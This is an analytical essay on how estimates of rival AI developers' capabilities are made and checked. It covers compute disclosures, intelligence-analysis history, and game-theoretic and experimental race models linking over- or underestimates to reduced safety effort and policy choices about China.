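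In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power it used for training. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point on social media, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He acknowledged that publishing the information would help competitors but thought the subject was too important to keep secret.

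Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, promptly revised his figures. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, or about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of computing. In the discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he cut that to about 25,000 chips' worth. He also pointed out that a statement about "most" models leaves room for the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations.

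Outsiders who overestimated Anthropic's computing power had underestimated how much it could achieve with each chip. They had not necessarily overestimated its models, whose abilities anyone could test. The same mistake could make a rival with few chips look weaker than it is. If Chinese laboratories can also find ways to achieve more with each chip, an American analyst who judges them mainly by their chips will underestimate them.

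backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. If a strong model needs fewer chips, a country can hide the project more easily. Nesov's reply was that it depends on which abilities are dangerous. If the newest methods cut the requirement to a third, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would still need 10^26, and stronger models would need more.

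Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments as well as final training runs. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power of 0.45. In this model, doubling the computing power for experiments would speed up progress by about 37% (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37), even if no training run grew.

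An analyst who counts only training runs would miss this, but one who also counts experiments has to decide which ones matter. Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest rule is to count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves out some safety work, and accept that it will sometimes count harmless activities. They think wrongly including an activity is better than wrongly leaving it out, because companies might relabel their work to escape a limit.

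### Intelligence units and rival teams

A permanent unit can follow a rival for years and learn how quickly it moves from one step to the next. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any U.S. government AGI project should have a division that tracks adversaries' AI progress, and Shanahan wants a continuing comparison of the United States, China and Russia. The Alsos Mission shows what a small group with technical knowledge can learn once it has access to people and documents.

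The CIA's cybernetics branch is a less encouraging example, because it kept issuing warnings after an expert panel had dismissed its work. A unit that exists to study a threat has little reason to report that the threat is small, and a unit inside a project built to win a race would have even less reason to do so.

Dividing the work among specialists can cause another problem. In 1973 the CIA's director, William Colby, abolished the office that drafted the NIEs and gave its work to separate officers for the Soviet Union, strategic weapons, conventional forces and other subjects. Garthoff says this left nobody responsible for a combined view of Soviet military aims, capabilities and doctrine. Similarly, if one office counts a rival's AI chips and another tests its models, both could miss that the rival is doing unusually well with the chips it has.

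A second team can challenge the first team's estimate, but the results depend on whom officials choose for it. The economists and computer scientists who reviewed the cybernetics reports in 1963 were not committed to a high estimate, and some of them knew the technology better than the CIA did. Most of Team B's members already thought the official estimates were too low. The exercise might have been fairer if a third group had argued that those estimates were too high.

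The 1960 review of Soviet manpower is a better model. The CIA took a specific number and made every contributor produce the evidence behind its share, rather than asking anyone for an alternative view of Soviet aims. For AI, a review team could ask which tests support a claim about how far a rival lags the frontier, who chose those tests and what result would change the estimate. CAISI already does part of this by testing Chinese models on tasks their developers did not select.

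### Disclosure that outsiders can check

A rival's own figures can be the best evidence available if someone can verify them. Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released a similar record two weeks earlier and wanted companies to use such figures to agree on limits. Disclosure can help competitors judge each other, whether or not it makes a race safer.

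Pretraining loss can be misleading by itself because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and get rewards for good results. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902), so it looked better after pretraining, but it scored lower on Anthropic's combined index of ability (137 compared with 149).

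The disclosure also showed how much outsiders miss when they judge a company by its public models. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the same index, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap was larger than the 4.8-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Even with good tests, a competitor that tested only released models would have underestimated Anthropic.

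In other cases, internal figures suggest that outsiders have overestimated AI. Researchers often describe a model's ability by its task horizon, the time a person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

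Those ratios reflect more than error. Benchmark tasks are tidier than daily research, so the two figures partly measure different things, and each company chose how to measure its own horizon. Independent testing has problems too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

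Someone therefore has to check what companies disclose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. OpenAI has also committed to having such evaluators, according to 机器之心.

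Access will not end every disagreement. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because he thinks Anthropic would have bought more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive. But they disagree about the cause of a measured change, a much narrower dispute than whether a rival has four missiles or 500.

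Anything similar would be harder to arrange between the United States and China. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but no single measurement shows what an AI model can do, and a government might hide its best model. Inspectors would need to see chips, training records and models, all of which have commercial and military value. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests developing the inspection technology outside any secret AI project, so that the people developing it would need less strict security clearances and could work with other countries.

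Negotiators could also choose figures that are hard to fake. Kaplan points out that a company could make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. To make a model look weaker on a broad set of tests, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its evaluators. Exaggerating a model's ability is even harder on tests that outsiders run themselves. Khrushchev, who claimed in a speech to have a missile production line, could not have produced 500 missiles for inspectors to count.

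## How a wrong estimate can make AI development less safe

An overestimate of a rival's capability can cause an accident only if a developer believes the estimate, concludes that its own lead is small, spends less time or money on safety, and then releases or runs a system with a fault that more careful work would have caught.

Suppose an AI company plans to test a new model for six months, then hears that a rival will release an equally good one in two months. It cuts its testing to one month, but the rival turns out to be a year away from release. The company has given up five months of testing unnecessarily. It might instead have doubted the report, or kept to its schedule because customers insisted on it. The skipped testing might also have revealed no faults.

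Researchers have mostly studied how a developer's lead affects its safety effort, largely with mathematical models. The models describe a safety-performance trade-off, the choice between spending effort on winning a technology race and on preventing accidents. They can show what competitors would do under exact assumptions, but not what AI companies and governments have done.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

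Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

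Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. In equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety is:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader took any more precautions than this, the other team would benefit from cutting its own precautions enough to win.

With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader wrongly believes that it is ahead by only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. It wins the race, but it would also have won with a safety level of 0.6.

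Armstrong and colleagues did not study this mistake, so it is an addition to their model. When teams in the model have information about each other's capabilities, that information is accurate. Equilibrium models usually assume that competitors' beliefs are unbiased, meaning that a state may be uncertain about its rival but does not consistently overestimate it.

The same method can show that if the leader underestimates its rival, it takes too many precautions and can lose. The table assumes full enmity. It also assumes that the rival can see how much safety the leader has chosen and cuts its own safety only as far as it must to win.

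| True lead | Lead the leader thinks it has | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Leader | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Rival | About 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Leader | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Rival | About 50% |

If the rival could not see the leader's choice, it might cut safety more than it needed to, which would raise the last figure in each row where the rival wins. Both mistakes make a disaster more likely when the true lead is large, but when it is small, a leader that estimates its rival correctly can be more dangerous than one that underestimates it.

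The harm also depends on enmity, e. If e is 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 can choose complete safety, but one that thinks it is ahead by only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2. If e is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety, so the same mistake doesn't reduce safety.

Armstrong and colleagues found that even accurate information about capabilities could increase the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have full enmity, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so the winner is likely to be reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public,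 even two strong teams cut corners if their capabilities are close. With five teams, the chance of disaster with public capabilities rises to 67%, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

### How much a small lead matters

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if the difference is tiny. Real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this by giving the state with the lower score some chance of winning. Their model includes decisiveness, m, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If the two states' scores are A and B, the state with score A wins with probability:

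P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A − B)))

Here exp is the exponential function. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52.5% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and more than 99% if m is 50.

Decisiveness affects whether it pays to cut corners. Suppose two equally capable states have both chosen complete safety, and each thinks that losing would be as bad as a disaster. Each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one of them lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, it gains a lead of 0.1, but its technology now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Its chance of winning safely becomes:

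- 0.525 × 0.9 ≈ 47% if m is 1
- 0.731 × 0.9 ≈ 66% if m is 10

Cutting corners makes the state worse off when decisiveness is 1 and better off when it is 10. Overestimating a rival is therefore most dangerous when a government or company also believes a small lead will decide the race.

A government might know exactly how good a rival's AI is and still hurry because it wrongly thinks that a lead of a few months will decide the competition. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can increase risk unnecessarily. They expect a lead to be less decisive while researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and more decisive once researchers are improving a known design. Ding and Anthropic's dispute over the value of a one- or two-year lead is partly about how decisive such a lead would be.

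Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, because the leader has less to fear and the laggard has less to gain. Rivals that discover they are close may cut safety drastically. Unless decisiveness is high, the first effect is stronger, and the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. In one numerical example, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6. At that point, a lead of 0.1 gives a state roughly a 65% chance of winning.

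DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while government tests by CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. The theoretical model implies that CAISI's figure should make American developers less inclined to cut corners. If CAISI had found a gap of only two weeks, publishing the result might have had the opposite effect.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate their results with historical races, but these are not strong tests of the model. They attribute the American missile build-up to a belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The number of missiles doesn't show how carefully the United States built them, and there is little evidence that this belief made American engineers neglect safety. The American estimates were also consistently too high, whereas states in the model are uncertain but unbiased. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that overestimating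 a rival may lead a state to invest too much in performance, but they cite earlier research for this rather than deriving it themselves.

### Which competitor makes the mistake

A competitor that is behind may be more dangerous than the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it may gamble on a technology it does not fully understand. In that case, catching up can reduce the danger, because the laggard can compete without taking such a large risk.

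The effect of an overestimate can therefore depend on who makes it. In the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where the higher score always wins, the laggard's safety is the leader's safety multiplied by 1 − e, where e is enmity. The table gives both sides' choices when enmity is 0.5.

| Lead | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the true lead is 0.6, but the leader overestimates its rival and thinks the lead is 0.1. The leader's safety falls from 1 to 0.2. Now suppose the true lead is 0.1, but the laggard overestimates the leader and thinks the lead is 0.6. The laggard's safety rises from 0.1 to 0.5, because it thinks it has less to gain from taking risks.

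American models have led Chinese ones on most broad tests, so an American developer that overestimates China is in the lead and has more safety to lose. A Chinese developer that overestimates the United States might give up on reaching the frontier first, but if it thinks it is only slightly behind, it might take the kind of gamble that Stafford and his co-authors describe.

### An experiment with a simulated AI race

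In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and asked them to act as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 units more, whatever the opponent did.

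The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

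A small lead was enough to win this race. If one player chose Unsafe once in a nine-round race and both otherwise chose Safe, that player would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60%, that one unsafe choice would carry a setback risk of only about 7% (60% divided by nine).

Fernández Domingos and Han recorded their main predictions before running the experiment. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people who were more willing to take risks in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither. The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum later.

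They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward, and the clearest was that players tended to respond to their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That increase would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

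The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe in an analysis that included the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048). Without the first-round choice, the reduction was about 21% and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, a larger lead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe choices.

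The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them. They also caution that the results are associations. A player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the opponent's last move.

Players could see both sides' progress, so they always knew who was ahead and by how much. The experiment therefore did not test whether a mistaken estimate makes people act less safely. To test that, researchers could give each player a report of the opponent's progress that is randomly too high or too low. If players whose reports were too high chose Unsafe more often, the estimates would be the likely cause. A setback in this experiment harmed only the player who took the risk. Researchers could also make it harm both players, as a disaster does in the race models.

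Players' tendency to copy their opponents could also spread a mistake. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that, with a maximum risk of 90%, the stable choice was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. Two players who follow this strategy keep choosing Safe as long as each knows what the other has done. If one wrongly thinks the other has chosen Unsafe, it chooses Unsafe in reply, and the other then copies that move. A false report that a rival laboratory has skipped its safety tests could have this effect even if everyone judged the rival's capability correctly.

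### Whether less safety work causes more accidents

In the race models, lower safety makes disaster more likely by definition. It is harder to know how much a particular cut in safety work would raise the risk at a real AI company. The first weeks of testing may reveal the worst faults, with later weeks adding little, or a serious fault may appear only after months of use.

Some supporters of faster development think speed can help safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, although they oppose racing. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, and such models might also do some of the research. If so, delaying new models would also delay safety research, and racing would reduce safety less than models of AI races suggest. This argument supports building capable models, but it gives a company no reason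 to shorten its tests before releasing one.

Comparing the accident rates of models that received more and less testing could mislead. If companies test their most dangerous models the longest, those models may still have more accidents than harmless ones that received little testing. It would be fairer to compare similar models, or versions of one model, that received different amounts of testing for reasons unrelated to their danger.

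### China as a reason to loosen AI rules

American politicians and companies have often cited foreign competition when arguing against AI regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives several examples from the first half of 2025:

- In January, President Trump issued an executive order that treated existing AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership.
- In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.
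- In March, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".
- In May, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States might otherwise lose the AI race to China. Congress did not enact the ban.

These examples show that people used competition as an argument. Showing that an overestimate of China led to a decision would also require evidence that the decision-makers believed the estimate, that it was too high, and that they would have decided differently with a more accurate one.

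Alarm over DeepSeek's R1 probably did not prompt Trump's January order, which he issued on the 23rd, four days before R1 shook the stock market. He has also continued to say that the United States is ahead, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him insisting that "we are leading China, and all others". His administration has nonetheless promised to remove what it considers unnecessary regulatory barriers to winning.

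In the race models, a larger lead lets a competitor take more precautions. American officials, however, have argued for fewer rules both because China is catching up and because the United States must keep its lead. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, for example, called for speed while claiming an American lead. If officials would support the same policy whether China was close or far behind, a better estimate would not change it.

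The proposed ban on state regulation is a better candidate, because its supporters warned of losing to China and the House voted on it four months after R1 appeared. But R1 had also shown that some experts were underestimating Chinese models. Lawmakers who thought China was only months behind could have been right, even if they were wrong that state laws would decide the race. The ban never took effect, so it cannot itself have reduced safety.

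Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI used competition with China to argue against restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material. OpenAI had a commercial reason to oppose these restrictions whatever China was doing, because they could raise its costs. Abiri thinks arguments of this kind persist because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. The arguments may still be correct, even if people repeat them out of self-interest.

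Abiri draws the opposite conclusion from China's progress. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that a lead that disappears so quickly is not worth a lasting loss of safety. Someone who accepts a high estimate of Chinese ability could therefore favour stricter rules. Abiri also argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. That may be true of clear rules that reduce legal uncertainty, but a long mandatory test would still delay a release.

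Opponents of a pause in AI development have also pointed to Chinese plans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the response of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, and argued that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage.

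Like China's 2017 plan, Alibaba's announcement was better evidence of ambition than of ability, and it did not show that the Chinese government had decided to race for superintelligence. A year later, Rendall and colleagues thought China did not yet appear determined to do so. The think tank's objection is somewhat persuasive against a pause by the United States alone, because Alibaba could benefit from extra time without being close to superintelligence, but it is much weaker against a pause that China joined.

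None of these examples involves a company that shortened its safety tests or moved up a release because it overestimated China. Showing that this had happened would require records of the original schedule, the new estimate and the reasons for the change. It would also require ruling out domestic competition as the cause, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have reasons to hurry to compete with one another even if every Chinese laboratory stopped work.

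### When an overestimate leads to caution

A company that believes its rivals are far ahead may decide that competing is not worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that an actor that learns it is far behind may give up and let its opponent win, which lowers the risk. An exaggerated estimate of a rival's lead could have the same effect. For example, a small laboratory might stop trying to build the most capable general model and make medical software instead. This would reduce the pressure on the leaders, but it might also remove a competitor that would have been more careful than they were.

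Fear of a rival can also make a government more willing to negotiate, especially if it fears losing control of AI more than it fears the rival. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either race or pause to make their technology as safe as possible. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. In their model, a catastrophe can be far worse than losing even for the bitterest rivals, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with full enmity thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

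A simplified example shows why this matters. Give a safe victory a value of 1, a safe defeat a value of 0 and a catastrophe a value of −C. If two equally capable states both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one of them races while the other pauses, assume that it is sure to finish first. Racing is then worth:

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C

This is less than 0.5 if C is greater than about 2.3. A state with a large lead would win even while pausing, so it has no reason to race. If it wrongly thinks its rival is level, it will be tempted to race only if C is below about 2.3. Whether the overestimate is dangerous therefore depends on how bad the state thinks a catastrophe would be.

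Even if both states would prefer a joint pause, each may race if it expects the other to break the agreement. Exaggerated reports of a rival's progress could make an agreement seem more urgent but the rival less trustworthy. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' growing concern about AI could make a pause more attractive. They cite polls and statements by AI researchers, but these are only indirect evidence of how the American and Chinese governments would weigh a catastrophe against a defeat.

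Governments may also respond by trying to slow their rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that someone who wants to win a race to AGI has reason to avoid rules at home and to hold competitors back. A government might restrict exports of advanced chips or require companies to protect their models better against theft. Better security makes it harder for criminals and rival states to steal a dangerous model, so it can reduce risk even if the estimate that prompted it was wrong.

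Export restrictions have a less certain effect on safety. They may lengthen the leader's lead, giving it more time for precautions, but they may also increase hostility. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a lead of 0.3 with enmity of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.6. If restrictions raise the lead to 0.4 and enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody can measure a country's enmity directly. A government that wants export controls to provide time for safety also has to use the time that way, which the controls do not require.

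An overestimate could be dangerous even if developers remained just as careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state might start a preventive war if it believed a rival was about to gain an AI powerful enough to dominate it. Rendall and colleagues add that, because AI is hard to count, two governments could reach very different conclusions about the balance of power, and each might enter a conflict expecting to win.

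### When an underestimate leads to complacency

A government that underestimates a rival may not hurry, but it can also fail to prepare. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States underestimated Soviet progress towards a satellite before Sputnik's launch in October 1957, and that President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American programme. After the launch, he raised the priority of Vanguard, a delayed American satellite project. An American launch attempt failed in December, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958.

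Eisenhower's earlier choice may not have been a mistake, since being second by four months did the United States little direct military harm. The same delay could matter more with AI if a rival's model could find unrepaired weaknesses in computer networks. A government that expected such a model in two years might put off repairs that it needed to finish in six months. It would then have to rush the repairs, with less time to check whether they caused new faults.
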